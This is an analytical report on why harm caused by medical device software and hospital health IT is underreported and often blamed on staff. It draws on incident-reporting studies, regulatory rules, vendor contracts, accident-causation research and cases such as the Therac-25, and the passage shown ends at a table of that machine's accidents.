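When software that is itself a medical device goes wrong, the most probable outcome is "indirect harm", according to guidance for manufacturers from the UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA (AI Standards Hub, *Guidance for manufacturers on reporting adverse incidents*). Indirect harm follows from what a professional or patient does, or fails to do, because of information from the software. The guidance lists misdiagnosis, delayed diagnosis, and late, inappropriate or absent treatment.

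The examples in the NHS's *Identifying adverse incidents for Software as a Medical Device* are ordinary. A calculator gets a sum wrong, and a patient is prescribed the wrong dose of a drug. A monitor in a care home measures someone's pulse or breathing rate incorrectly, which delays treatment. An app for detecting melanoma gives an inaccurate result, so the user decides not to see an expert. The MHRA's *Report on Adverse Event (AE) reporting in digital mental health technologies (DMHTs)* (August 2025) gives further examples, including AI assessments that lead to a misdiagnosis.

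In the melanoma case, the doctor who finds the tumour months later may be seeing the patient for the first time and may never hear about the app. The law firm Osborne Clarke explains that a manufacturer has to report an event only if, among other conditions, someone suspects that its device contributed. When harm is indirect, the people who see the injury often have no reason to suspect the device, so the harm may go unreported.

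Wallace and colleagues describe a patient's death in which the role of a computer system went unnoticed for months. A hospital's laboratory system passed only some test results to the database that its transplant team used, so staff checked physicians' electronic inboxes for the missing results and copied the important ones into the database. One patient's tests showed signs of organ rejection, but a coordinator deleted the notification without entering the result in the database, and the physician never saw it. Staff found the original result in the electronic health record only when the patient came back to the hospital with a failing transplant. The patient died of rejection several months after the deletion.

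Without that discovery, people could easily have blamed the death on a transplant that failed despite proper care. Even with it, the coordinator's mistake is the most visible one, although the coordinator had to do the job by hand only because the two systems were not fully linked.

### When the harm looks like an ordinary one

The harms from the unknown queue also looked like the patients' illnesses getting worse. One patient with swollen legs never got the compression stockings a doctor had ordered, and went to urgent care about six months later with worse swelling. A psychiatrist ordered a four-week follow-up for a homeless patient at risk of suicide, but nobody scheduled it. Six weeks after the first appointment, the patient called a crisis line with a suicide plan and was hospitalized. Swelling and depression can worsen even in patients who receive all their care on time, so neither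 outcome suggests a software failure.

Other software failures resemble staff mistakes. In two of Wallace and colleagues' cases, pharmacists entered drug orders in the wrong patient's record. One system had no check that the right record was open, and the other let users open two patients' records at once. Both incidents were recorded as medication errors. Wallace and colleagues say that the frontline staff who write most reports may not know that software contributed. A confusing default in a menu of doses is not obvious to them in the way a network failure is.

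A numerical example shows how far this can go. Suppose a hospital gives 10,000 doses of medication a week, and staff normally miss 5.0% of them, or 500. After a software update that loses some orders, the rate rises to 5.5%, or 550. If nothing else has changed, the update is responsible for 50 missed doses a week. The attributable fraction, meaning the share of all the harms of one kind that would not have happened without a given cause, is

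(5.5 − 5.0) / 5.5 = 0.5 / 5.5 ≈ 9%

Suppose a reviewer goes through the 550 charts one at a time, and the charts look alike. Writing "staff omission" on every chart would be right for 500 of them, or 91%, while writing "software" on every chart would be right for only 9%. Blaming staff is therefore the best guess for each chart. Even a careful, honest reviewer with no bias in favour of computers would end up blaming staff for all 2,600 doses a year that the hospital misses because of the update.

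The effect shows up only when someone compares the rates before and after the update, and it takes tens of thousands of doses to tell such a small rise from chance. The comparison also gives only a net figure, since the update may have prevented some omissions while causing others. Some errors by AI-enabled medical devices also become visible only across many patients.

The software's contribution is harder to notice when the harm was already common. Suppose the same update had instead caused 50 cases a week of a mistake that staff normally make once a week. The number of extra harms would be the same, but the attributable fraction would be 50/51, or 98%. A pharmacist used to seeing one such case a week would probably start looking for a cause within days.

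## Why most harm is never reported, and who has a duty or a reason to report it

When reviewers read hospital patients' charts, they find far more harm than staff have reported. A nurse or pharmacist who notices a harm often has no legal duty to report it, has little time to do so, and may have reasons to keep quiet. Manufacturers must report harms involving products that count as medical devices, but many of their reports arrive late.

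### Comparing reports with patients' charts

Researchers measure underreporting by comparing reports with a fuller count of harm to the same patients, usually taken from their charts. *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) covers 795 adults admitted to three large US hospitals in October 2004. Reviewers searched the charts for triggers, such as an abnormal laboratory result, an order to stop a drug or a dose of an antidote. When they found one, they read further to decide whether medical care had injured the patient, because a trigger alone doesn't prove that anything went wrong. A physician then checked their conclusions.

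The researchers compared this method with the hospitals' voluntary reports and with an automated search of the diagnosis codes in discharge records. American Medical News (2011) gives the results by severity:

| Harm to the patient | Chart review | Discharge codes | Voluntary reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary, needed treatment | 204 | 23 | 0 |
| Temporary, prolonged the stay | 124 | 7 | 2 |
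| Permanent | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Needed life-saving treatment | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Death | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 354 | 35 | 4 |

Voluntary reports identified 4 of the 393 harms, or 1%, and none of the deaths. Neglect probably doesn't explain this, because all three hospitals had invested heavily in patient safety. At one of them, a physician-led team also examined everything on file about the sampled patients. Chart review had identified 95% of the patients with at least one harm, while voluntary reports had identified none.

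Classen and colleagues counted any unintended physical injury that medical care contributed to and that needed at least extra monitoring, whether or not anyone could have prevented it. The 1% therefore doesn't mean that staff hid 99% of their mistakes. An infection after competent surgery would count, and few nurses would think to file an incident report about one.

*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, a 2012 report by the Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), found a higher reporting rate. It used a national sample of patients who left hospital in October 2008 and were covered by Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people over 65. Investigators identified harms to these patients, then asked the hospitals for any incident reports about those harms. The hospitals' systems had captured an estimated 14%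 of them. Another 61% were events that staff did not see as reportable, and the remaining 25% were events that staff commonly reported but had not reported this time. Even excluding the events that staff did not see as reportable, the systems had captured only 14 of every 39 harms, or 36%.

HHS OIG's 2025 follow-up, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, was based on patients who left hospital in October 2018. Reviewers had found 299 harms among 770 patients, and hospitals supplied information about 266 of the harms, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. The hospitals had captured 94 of those 266 (35%) and missed 49%. Investigators couldn't tell whether the hospitals had captured the other 16%.

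That is much higher than 14%, but the follow-up also counted harms that hospitals had found through other kinds of surveillance. Reviews of medical records had flagged 54% of the captured harms, and real-time patient monitoring 40%. Staff may therefore have been no more likely to file a report than ten years earlier. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* page calls the two sets of results similar.

All these figures cover harm of every kind from medical care, and none measures how often harm caused by software is reported. Staff may well report a sudden computer outage more often than the average harm. They probably report quieter software failures less often than average, because the effects often look like the patient's illness. Hospitals said that 20% of the harms they missed in the follow-up were difficult to distinguish from underlying disease, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals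 miss 49% of patient harm events*.

### Estimating the harms that neither method found

Chart review misses harms too. Capture–recapture, a method that ecologists use to count animals, estimates a total from the overlap between two incomplete counts.

Suppose a hospital's staff report 40 harms, reviewers find 120 in the charts, and 12 harms appear on both lists. Staff therefore reported 12 of the reviewers' 120, or 10%. If they reported the same share of the harms that the reviewers missed, their 40 reports are 10% of all the harms, and the total is

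40 × 120 / 12 = 400

The two lists contain only 148 different harms between them (40 + 120 − 12), so another 252 are on neither.

This method works only if being on one list makes a harm neither more nor less likely to be on the other. Suppose the 400 harms are only the visible ones, and another 200 can't be recognised from the bedside or the chart. Staff and reviewers find none of those 200, so the counts are still 40, 120 and 12, and the estimate is still 400. The true total is 600, so staff reported 6.7% of the harms, not 10%. The estimate is also too low, though by less, if dramatic harms tend to appear on both lists and subtle ones on neither.

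The estimate can also be too high. If staff mostly report falls and reviewers mostly find infections, the overlap will be small whatever the total. An overlap of 6 would double the estimate to 800.

The formula can't be applied to the three-hospital study because the study's counts for the three methods add up to exactly 393, which leaves no overlap to divide by. But Classen and colleagues say their total is probably a minimum, because they relied on what the charts contained.

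That limitation matters for software. If staff had treated the hypothetical painkiller overdose with an antidote, a reviewer would probably find it, whether a nurse or a program had caused it. But a follow-up visit that nobody scheduled leaves no antidote or abnormal result in the chart. And if a defect keeps physicians' notes out of the chart, reviewers have to work from a record that the defect itself has made incomplete.

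### Missing and late reports about devices

The oldest estimate for devices comes from GAO's *Medical Devices* (1986), for which investigators asked a national sample of community hospitals about their most significant problems with ten kinds of device during 1984. FDA had heard about only 1% of these problems. Hospitals had reported 51% of them to someone outside, usually the manufacturer or a distributor, and 83% of those reports were oral. About half of the health professionals surveyed didn't know that FDA had a reporting system.

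Only 9% of the problems in the GAO survey had hurt anyone, but hospitals had told an outside organisation about fewer than half of those. Worn-out equipment was the main cause of about a third of the problems, and GAO did not give a separate figure for software. The survey also covers a period before manufacturers had to report, so it is weak evidence of reporting rates today.

One of its findings, still useful for thinking about software, is that hospitals were more likely to report a problem outside the hospital if they blamed the manufacturer than if they blamed the user. The formula in the first section puts reporting before naming the cause, but people often settle on a cause before they decide whether to report, so misattribution can lead to underreporting. A ward manager who concludes that a nurse mistyped a dose, for example, may see nothing to tell the manufacturer.

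Medical device manufacturers have had to report to FDA since December 1984. GAO's *Medical Devices* (1989) found that only about 25% of the companies FDA expected to hear from had reported in any given year, although GAO couldn't accurately determine how many had broken the rule. According to GAO, hospitals still rarely reported, so Congress extended the duty to them in 1990.

Manufacturers now file the vast majority of device reports. In *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025) examined the 4.4 million manufacturer reports that FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022, comparing when the manufacturer said it had learned of each event with when FDA received the report. According to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, 71% met the 30-day deadline,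 4.5% arrived after 31 to 180 days, and 9.1% took longer than that. The late reports included 1,004 deaths and 198,051 injuries.

BMJ Group announced that over 1.2 million reports missed the deadline. That total includes 685,094 reports with missing or invalid dates, some of which may have been on time. About 600,500 were demonstrably late, or 16% of those with usable dates. Reports were late more often for the riskiest class of device (22.4%) than for the least risky (6.9%). These figures, too, cover all kinds of devices and faults.

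Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports. BD, which makes infusion pumps, was one of the companies with the most late reports. BD told MedTech Dive that it had not delayed passing on customers' complaints. It said the reports came from a review of 2 million service records, going back to 2018, that followed an inspection in March 2020. If so, BD's service records contained reportable events that the company had not previously recognised as such.

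Everhart and colleagues could study only reports that eventually arrived, and nobody knows how many such events remain unreported in other companies' repair records. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette and ProPublica found that Philips had accumulated thousands of reports about its breathing machines before it notified the FDA. That case involved crumbling foam, not software, but a company could hold on to complaints about a program in the same way.

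Hospitals don't always meet their reporting obligations either. Of the 94 harms that hospitals had captured in the Inspector General's follow-up, Medicare or state rules required them to report 15 to an outside body. They reported five, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*.

### Why staff don't report

About 45% of health professionals in surveys say they have encountered an adverse event involving a medical device, but only about 17% have ever reported one, according to *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey*. The results varied widely between surveys. The share of events that staff report could be much lower than these percentages suggest, because someone who has seen ten events and reported one counts as having reported.

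Some staff don't connect an adverse event with the device, and some don't know how to report it. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* (Kale, Dattani and colleagues, 2024) lists both among the causes of poor reporting, along with a general culture of not reporting.

The Institute of Medicine's *Health IT and Patient Safety* (2012) has the fullest discussion of health IT. Its committee found fewer reported errors than it had expected, and concluded that people often fail to recognise harm from health IT and usually don't report it when they do. This conclusion is specifically about software, but it is a judgment based on sparse evidence. The committee supported it by citing evidence that other kinds of harm are rarely reported, including the study by Classen and colleagues.

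One obstacle to reporting is that many problems with health IT arise in the middle of treatment, when staff have to find another way to care for the patient. By the time they are free to write a report, they may have forgotten which screen they were on or what they clicked. The committee suggested a button in the EHR that would let staff report a hazard with one click.

Fear also discourages reporting. A hospital may have spent years and a great deal of money on its record system, and the committee thought staff might worry about seeming to criticise the managers who chose it. People can also incriminate themselves by reporting a problem. The nurse in the first section who typed 2 can't describe the dose box that changed its units without admitting to entering the wrong dose. Aviation regulators waive many penalties for pilots who report their own unintentional violations, and the committee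 similarly wanted reports on health IT to be confidential and not lead to punishment.

People also need to believe that a report will achieve something. VA once had two non-punitive reporting systems, an internal one and an external one modelled on the confidential system for pilots. Over ten years, the internal system received more than 1,000 reports for every report to the external one. VA used internal reports to draw up action plans and then checked whether staff had carried them out. The external system had no such process. Staff may have preferred the internal system for that reason, but they may also have been more used to it. VA had also intended the external system mainly for people unwilling to use the internal one.

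Staff in many hospitals would have reason to doubt that a report will lead to any change. The Inspector General's follow-up had enough information to tell what hospitals had done about 48 of the captured harms. Hospitals had investigated 17 and made improvements after 11, according to Fierce Healthcare.

### Health IT that isn't a medical device

Hospital record systems mostly fall outside the FDA's reporting rules. In 2012, the agency said it had the authority to regulate them but had chosen not to use it, though a few makers of these systems reported problems voluntarily.

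The Institute of Medicine committee wanted to make reporting mandatory for companies that make and sell health IT and keep it voluntary for users. It also proposed an independent federal body to investigate deaths, injuries and unsafe conditions, similar to the one that investigates air accidents. If these measures failed, the FDA was to regulate health IT. One member disagreed and wanted the FDA to do so immediately, in the same class as the riskiest medical devices.

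Congress instead wrote much of the exemption into law. Section 3060 of the 21st Century Cures Act, passed in December 2016, removed several kinds of software from the legal definition of a medical device. These include administrative programs, programs that only store, transfer or display medical data, and certified electronic patient records that don't analyse the data for diagnosis or treatment. Some software that advises doctors is also exempt if the doctor can independently review the basis for the advice. The FDA can bring a type of software back under its rules if it finds the software reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

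There are reasons to treat health IT differently. The committee pointed out that FDA's rules suit products that work out of the box, whereas hospitals customise their record systems and vendors keep changing them. Its members disagreed about how regulation would affect innovation.

Under the exemption, similar injuries can still carry very different reporting duties. If a pump drops a decimal point and the overdose kills a patient, the manufacturer has to report it to FDA. But when a patient dies because the cancellation of an order never reached the pharmacy's computer, and neither the ordering system nor the pharmacy's system counts as a device, nobody is required to report the death to FDA.

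### Contracts that shifted liability and restricted disclosure

Even when hospitals wanted to warn others about a software problem, their contracts could forbid it. According to Penn Medicine, Ross Koppel of the University of Pennsylvania and the software designer David Kreda argued in the Journal of the American Medical Association in 2009 that health IT vendors were virtually "liability-free". Vendors relied on the legal doctrine of the "learned intermediary", which holds doctors, nurses and pharmacists responsible because, as trained professionals, they should catch a program's mistakes before they reach a patient.

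Clinicians can sometimes notice software errors. Koppel and Kreda described a trauma team that noticed a program had miscalculated the pressure inside patients' skulls. But they also mentioned software that confused kilograms with pounds when working out doses, and software that wrongly removed warnings about fatal drug allergies. A doctor can't easily notice that a warning is missing. Koppel and Kreda did not want vendors to be liable for misuse or for medical circumstances that nobody could have known in advance.

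Some contracts required hospitals to compensate the vendor for injury claims even when the hospital had not caused the injury. Most also prohibited hospitals from openly disclosing problems with the software, even to its other customers, according to Koppel and Kreda. POLITICO later obtained 11 contracts from hospitals that used electronic health record software, and 10 of them restricted disclosure, Healthcare Dive reported. The sample is not representative, but it covers six of the largest vendors in the country.

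Vendors told POLITICO that the wording was mostly there to protect their intellectual property. David Classen, who led the chart review study and served on the Institute of Medicine committee, disagreed. According to MedCity News, insiders had told him that the confidentiality and intellectual property clauses were the biggest barriers to reporting adverse events.

A task force of the American Medical Informatics Association took a position between the two. Its paper, *Challenges in ethics, safety, best practices, and oversight regarding HIT vendors*, by Goodman, Berner and colleagues, accepted that companies' concerns about liability and intellectual property might be valid, but said that patient safety should come first. The task force included Koppel and employees of GE Healthcare and Siemens, so this was not only the view of the vendors' critics.

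It is hard to say how much harm went unreported because of these contracts. The Institute of Medicine committee called the ban on sharing information the most critical barrier to patient safety and transparency, but acknowledged that there was little evidence of its effect. A nurse who doesn't suspect the software won't report it, whatever the contract says. The clauses probably did more to stop hospitals from telling each other about problems they had found than to stop staff from reporting them. Liability terms could also give a hospital less reason to investigate, since proving that the software was at fault might not help it recover any money.

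The Cures Act, which exempted much health IT from device rules, also led to a ban on these restrictions. *§ 170.403 Communications* (eCFR) bars developers of federally certified health IT from prohibiting or restricting communication about subjects including the product's usability and its ability to exchange data with other systems. The rule also protects screenshots and videos, according to ONC (2022), the federal office that runs the certification program. The government issued the rule in 2020 but postponed the compliance dates because of the COVID-19 pandemic, according to ONC's *Certification Companion Guide* (2020).

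Vendors then had to tell their customers about the change. ModMed's *Communication Condition of Certification Notice* promises not to enforce any contract language that conflicts with the rule. NextGen Healthcare's *Important Communications Condition and Maintenance of Certification Notice* acknowledges that "some EHR vendors were known to maintain" gag clauses.

The rule gives hospitals more freedom to speak, but it doesn't require anyone to report, and it doesn't change liability terms. If someone at a hospital realises that a confusing dose box is the problem, the hospital can now send a screenshot of it to every other hospital that uses the same certified system.

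## How a cause is chosen, and why it is so often a person

Someone reporting a harm has to say what caused it, and there are usually several true answers. Take the dose box that switched from milligrams to milligrams per kilogram. The patient was hurt because a doctor prescribed the painkiller, the box changed its units, the nurse typed 2 without noticing the change, the program accepted a huge dose, and no colleague checked it. If any one of these had been different, the patient would probably have been fine. The answer to "would this have happened without X?" is therefore "probably not" for all five, so the reporter can't use that question to choose which one to write down.

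*The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) describes major accidents as combinations of many factors, each necessary but not sufficient. Reason separates active failures, which have an immediate effect and usually come from front-line staff, from latent failures, which can lie dormant for years. Latent failures tend to come from people far away in time and place, such as designers, managers and regulators. The nurse's typing is an active failure and the dose box is a latent one. Whoever designed the box may have left the company before the hospital bought the system.

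People also tend to pick out whatever departed from the normal. Awad and Levine (2020) cite research showing that an event seems more like a cause if it was unusual or broke a rule. This makes software less likely to be seen as the cause. The dose box changes its units every time anyone opens a new file, so it was behaving as usual on the day of the overdose, and the unusual event was a mistake by a nurse who normally gets doses right.

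### Where an inquiry stops

An investigator can always ask "why?" once more. The nurse typed 2 because the box had shown milligrams a minute earlier. The box changed because its designers wanted to support dosing by weight. They didn't notice the danger because they never watched a nurse use the box on a busy ward, perhaps because the company was late with the release. None of these is a natural place to stop. In *Event analysis and the problem of causality*, the safety researcher Rasmussen argued that naming causes after an accident depends on a pragmatic "stop-rule" for ending the analysis.

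Investigators often stop at a cause they can fix. *What you find is not always what you fix*, based on interviews with 22 Swedish accident investigators from different fields, reports that many investigations ended at "preventable causes", which were those that could practically be remedied at the time. Investigators may also lack the staff to go further. In *The context and habits of accident investigation practices*, a survey of 108 Swedish investigators in healthcare, transport, nuclear power and rescue services, respondents described their staffing as rather scarce. They also differed in how far they saw the "human factor" as a dominant cause of accidents, so the recorded cause may depend partly on who investigates.

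A hospital that can't rewrite a vendor's program can still retrain a nurse within a week, so if it stops at the first cause it can act on, it will stop at the nurse. Recommendations from healthcare investigations fit this pattern. *Investigators are human too* (Lea, Budworth and colleagues, 2025) reports that the overwhelming majority are weak measures, such as reminders, new policies and more training, and that these most often target individuals' behavior.

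A manager who has to make a ward safer quickly can sensibly stop investigating before finding the most important cause. But the recorded causes are misleading when a researcher later counts them as if each were the most important one. Rasmussen observed that the "root cause" is typically an error by someone directly involved, such as a pilot, a process operator or a train driver.

### Hindsight and the outcome

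Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable after learning how it turned out. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff called it the "knew-it-all-along" effect, as *When common cognitive biases impact debriefing conversations* explains. It is among the better-established findings in psychology. *Complexity in simulation-based education* cites a review that identified more than 800 published articles on it.

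Someone who knows that the patient nearly died will look at the screen, see "mg/kg" beside the box, and wonder how anyone could have missed it. The nurse saw the same letters among dozens of others, with no reason to think they mattered. Dekker (2002), in *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents*, warns that investigators easily become "retrospective outsiders" who see the outcome as inevitable and point out where people went wrong, without explaining much about why they acted as they did.

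Hindsight should make the designer's decision look just as foolish if the investigator considers it, but the investigator usually doesn't see it.

Lea and colleagues tested a related effect, outcome bias, in which people judge the same action more harshly because it ended badly. They gave 212 members of the public, healthcare staff and patient safety experts three invented incidents: a fall, a problem with an X-ray and a wrong dose. Each came with investigation findings. The events and contributing factors stayed the same, but depending on the version, the patient suffered little or no harm, suffered severe harm, or died.

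Participants' average rating of the staff's responsibility, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose modestly from 2.99 for little or no harm to 3.16 for severe harm and 3.25 for death. More worryingly, 18 of the 71 healthcare staff chose at least one punitive recommendation when the patient died, compared with 9 when there was little or no harm. Lea and colleagues found that experts held staff less responsible in general and were less influenced by the outcome. Still, 10 of the 41 experts chose a punitive recommendation after a death, compared with 6 after little or no harm.

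The participants volunteered through social media and were not carrying out a real investigation, so these effects may be larger or smaller in hospitals. The direction of the effects still matters for what gets recorded, because people judge staff most harshly over deaths and serious injuries, which are also the cases they are most likely to investigate.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human operator of an automated system can play a similar role, absorbing the blame for a failure they had little control over. But blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation and harms the person.

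One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of how much cooling water was left in a crucial part of the system, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the reactor's core melted.

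Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The presidential commission on the accident called for more attention to how people and control systems interact, but it also concluded that "except for human failures" this would have been a minor incident. It might also have been minor if the control room had had the missing indicator. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made things worse, but points out that "human error" generally means the operator's error, even though humans also designed the control room.

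The definition of a malfunction can also direct blame toward people. In the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which Elish also discusses, ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the crew, and the crew then stalled the aircraft. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the software has met that specification, the pilots are the only remaining part of the system that could have malfunctioned.

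Elish's account rests on a few well-known accidents, and mostly on press coverage of them, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens. Elish also says that not every automated system has a moral crumple zone. Reporters blamed the computer in the case of the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, but by then months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish expects crumple zones mainly immediately after a highly publicized accident. Hospital incident reports get little publicity, but staff also write them soon after the event, before anyone has examined the software.

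### What changed when the manufacturer investigated

If staff often blame people for software problems, later investigations should change some of their conclusions. This can be checked in Sweden, where manufacturers must investigate when a health professional reports an incident involving a medical device or health IT system. *Assessing the healthcare quality issues for digital incident reporting in Sweden* (Jabin, Steen and colleagues, 2023) compared what staff wrote with what the manufacturers concluded in 37 incidents reported between June 2019 and June 2021, and classified each account as pointing to a human or a technical factor.

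| Staff's description | Incidents | Manufacturer: human | Manufacturer: technical | Manufacturer: both | No usable conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 8 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Technical | 28 | 8 | 17 | 0 | 3 |
| Unclear | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The factor changed in 15 of the 37 incidents. Jabin and colleagues describe this as "over two-thirds", but it is 41%, or 47% of the 32 incidents that had a clear factor both before and after. The totals changed little because changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. Human factors went from 8 to 10 and technical factors from 28 to 24 (counting the mixed case in both).

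Staff had described eight of the incidents as human problems. Seven of these had a usable conclusion from the manufacturer, which attributed all seven wholly or partly to technology. In one, a patient's record went out with another patient's summary because the software had threaded messages together incorrectly, although it looked as if a member of staff had sent the wrong information.

Staff also struggled to explain problems they did recognize as technical. In one incident, doses that patients had already received didn't appear in the list of administered drugs. Staff could only describe what they saw, and later testing revealed the software error. In another, they thought information was missing from a patient's record, but the system was withholding it by default to comply with data protection law.

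Seven out of seven tells us less than it seems to. Even if these had been a random sample of incidents blamed on people, the true share involving technology could plausibly be as low as 60%. The sample was also far from random, because the agency that supplied the reports had already separated health IT incidents from those involving other devices, and chose only those with a completed investigation. If a nurse had written only "I gave the wrong dose", nobody would have had a reason to send the report to a software company, and it probably wouldn't be in the sample. This selection may also be why staff initially described three-quarters of the incidents as technical.

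The manufacturers also had an interest in the result, since a company would usually rather find that a customer misused its product than that the product was faulty. This makes the seven conclusions that implicated technology more believable, because the companies reached them against their own interest, and it is a reason to be more careful with the eight that changed from a technical cause to a human one.

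Those eight may still include real user errors. In four of them, the investigation found that someone had entered or retrieved the wrong information, or had failed to enter or retrieve it. But in the other four, Jabin and colleagues classed the problem itself as one with system configuration or the interface between systems. "Human" in these cases may refer to whoever set up the software, not to the nurse or doctor using it, so the software could still have caused the harm.

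### Clinicians and technologists see different causes

*Perceptual Gaps Between Clinicians and Technologists on Health Information Technology-Related Errors* (Ndabu, Mulgund and colleagues, 2021) compared how 5 clinicians and 6 health IT professionals explained the same 12 errors, taken from published studies. Participants could name as many causes as they liked. Clinicians tended to point to people, working processes and context, such as heavy workloads or a change of nurse, while the IT professionals tended to point to the software's design and functions.

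The clinicians were more likely to name conditions on the ward, and the technologists to name technical faults, which isn't what one would expect if everyone were protecting their own profession. Perhaps people most easily see the kinds of causes they deal with every day. If so, the profession of the person who fills in the report affects which cause is reported, and in hospitals that person is usually a clinician.

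The two groups also wanted different remedies. When a doctor had several patients' charts open and used the wrong one, the technologists all wanted to allow only one open chart at a time. Clinicians wanted to keep several open because they move between patients, and they cared more about how easily a doctor could notice the mistake. The technologists often added that "the doctor should double-check", so even people who saw a software problem expected the user to catch it.

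The difference was less clear-cut than this summary suggests. The clinicians named some part of the technology for all 12 errors. For the case in which someone pasted notes into the wrong patient's chart, they listed the application among the causes, while the technologists listed only clinical staff and the inpatient setting. In the interviews, however, the technologists also criticized the user interface. Ndabu and colleagues call the work a pilot study. It had only 11 participants, most of them trained at affiliated institutions in the northeastern United States, so a few people's opinions could account for much of the pattern. All the participants also knew that the errors involved IT, which someone writing an incident report may not know.

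### Do people blame humans more than machines?

In real accidents it is hard to tell whether people blame the operator unfairly or because the operator did more wrong. Experiments can hold the mistakes constant. Awad and Levine asked people about invented crashes in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. One driver controlled the car, and the other was supposed to step in if the first made a mistake. Either could be a human or a machine. Participants used 100-point scales to rate how much each driver was to blame and, in most of the studies, how far each had caused the death.

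In some of the stories, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the backup did nothing, so both were at fault. In these cases, participants gave the human about 17 points more blame than the machine in each of the first two studies. The machine was also blamed less when it shared the driving with a human, although the crash was the same. A fully automated car scored 75.6 for failing to swerve, compared with 59.5 when it had a human backup and 48.5 when it was the backup to a human driver.

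The gap shrank in more realistic tests. It was about 11 points when participants read a mock newspaper article, and only 2.6 points when Awad and Levine repeated that test with a representative sample of 2,000 Americans. The gap's direction was fairly consistent across demographic groups, but an average gap of 2.6 points is too small to explain why software is so rare in records of harm.

A small difference in blame could still matter on a form that has room for only one cause. In the representative sample, the human and the machine both scored between 66 and 70. Someone who blames the human only slightly more than the machine will write "driver" every time if they have to choose.

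People were willing to blame a machine when it alone was at fault. In other versions of the story, the main driver was on a safe course and the backup driver swerved into the pedestrian. Participants put most of the blame on whichever driver had made the mistake, and in the first study it made no reliable difference whether that driver was a human or a machine. When a machine wrongly overrode a human, participants blamed the machine more than the human.

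That result counts against the idea that people are reluctant to hold machines responsible. But the participants had read exactly what each driver did, whereas a nurse looking at an overdosed patient has no paragraph explaining that the dose box changed its units. The experiments therefore leave out the difficulty of finding out that the software did anything wrong, which is probably the bigger problem in practice.

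### Is it a mistake to ask for one cause?

Some safety researchers would reject the choice between nurse and software. In *The Field Guide*, a handbook on investigating human error, Dekker argues that there is no root or primary cause. Jabin (2026) argues in *A qualitative, multi-framework methodology for analysing health information technology–related patient safety incidents* that safety problems in healthcare rarely come from a single failure, and that no single classification system can capture the range of problems with health IT. On this view, a database that lists one cause per accident mostly records the point at which people stopped investigating.

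The objection is right about single causes, but harms can still be misattributed. "Nurse entered incorrect dose" leaves out the dose box even if nobody calls the nurse's error the root cause. The obvious remedy is to ask for every contributing factor.

There is some evidence that this helps. Reason cites a nuclear industry body's analysis of 180 significant events reported in 1983 and 1984, which found 387 root causes, or about two per event. Design deficiencies made up 33% of the causes, and Reason says operators initiated only about 8%. The figures are old and come from an industry that investigates its failures unusually thoroughly, but they show that the designer's contribution can appear in the record alongside the operator's. The labels could still mislead, since the largest category, at 52%, was called "human performance problems", and the biggest item in it was deficient procedures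 or documentation.

Other evidence is less encouraging. Participants in Lea and colleagues' experiment all saw the same list of contributing factors but still held staff more responsible when the patient died. Nobody judged the incidents without a list, so the experiment can't show whether the list reduced the bias. The clinicians and technologists in Ndabu and colleagues' study could name several causes for each error but still named different ones. Reports to the FDA can already carry several problem codes, yet few of the codes reporters choose refer to software. A hospital with a list of six causes may also act only on the two it can fix cheaply.

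Listing more causes helps most when somebody knows the software played a role but thinks the nurse's mistake mattered more. It helps much less when nobody knows the software was involved. The staff who seemed to have sent out the wrong patient's summary could have listed tiredness, interruptions and a confusing screen, and still missed the error in the message threading. They could have added "possible software fault" as a precaution, but if staff did that on every form, the entry would no longer help anyone find the incidents in which the software had failed.

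## What happens when only the maker can examine the software

Someone who suspects the software usually has to ask its maker, who has the source code, the logs of what the program did and the complaints from other customers. If a patient is injured by a machine that seems to work, for example, the hospital can't check these records itself. AI companies hold the same kinds of records for their chatbots.

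The maker's engineers may fail to reproduce the fault and report that the system is working properly. The hospital knows only about its own case, and its contract may stop it from discussing the case with other hospitals, so it is likely to accept the report and look for another cause. Ten hospitals could have the same fault, each believing that no other hospital has had the problem.

Sometimes the maker is right, since people do blame computers for their own mistakes. But in three well-documented cases the first explanation was wrong, and the truth took between seven months and about 20 years to come out.

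### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine that treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. Its maker was AECL, a company owned by the Canadian government. Hospitals installed eleven of the machines, and six patients received massive overdoses from them between June 1985 and January 1987. In *An Investigation of Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) pieced together what happened from lawsuits, letters and government files.

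| Accident | First explanation |
|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | The patient's disease or a normal reaction to treatment |
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | A faulty switch |
| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | "Cause unknown" |
| Tyler, Texas, March 1986 | An electric shock |
| Tyler, Texas, April 1986 | A software fault, which the hospital physicist reproduced within days |
| Yakima, Washington, January 1987 | A second software fault, which AECL found after a week of checking the hardware |

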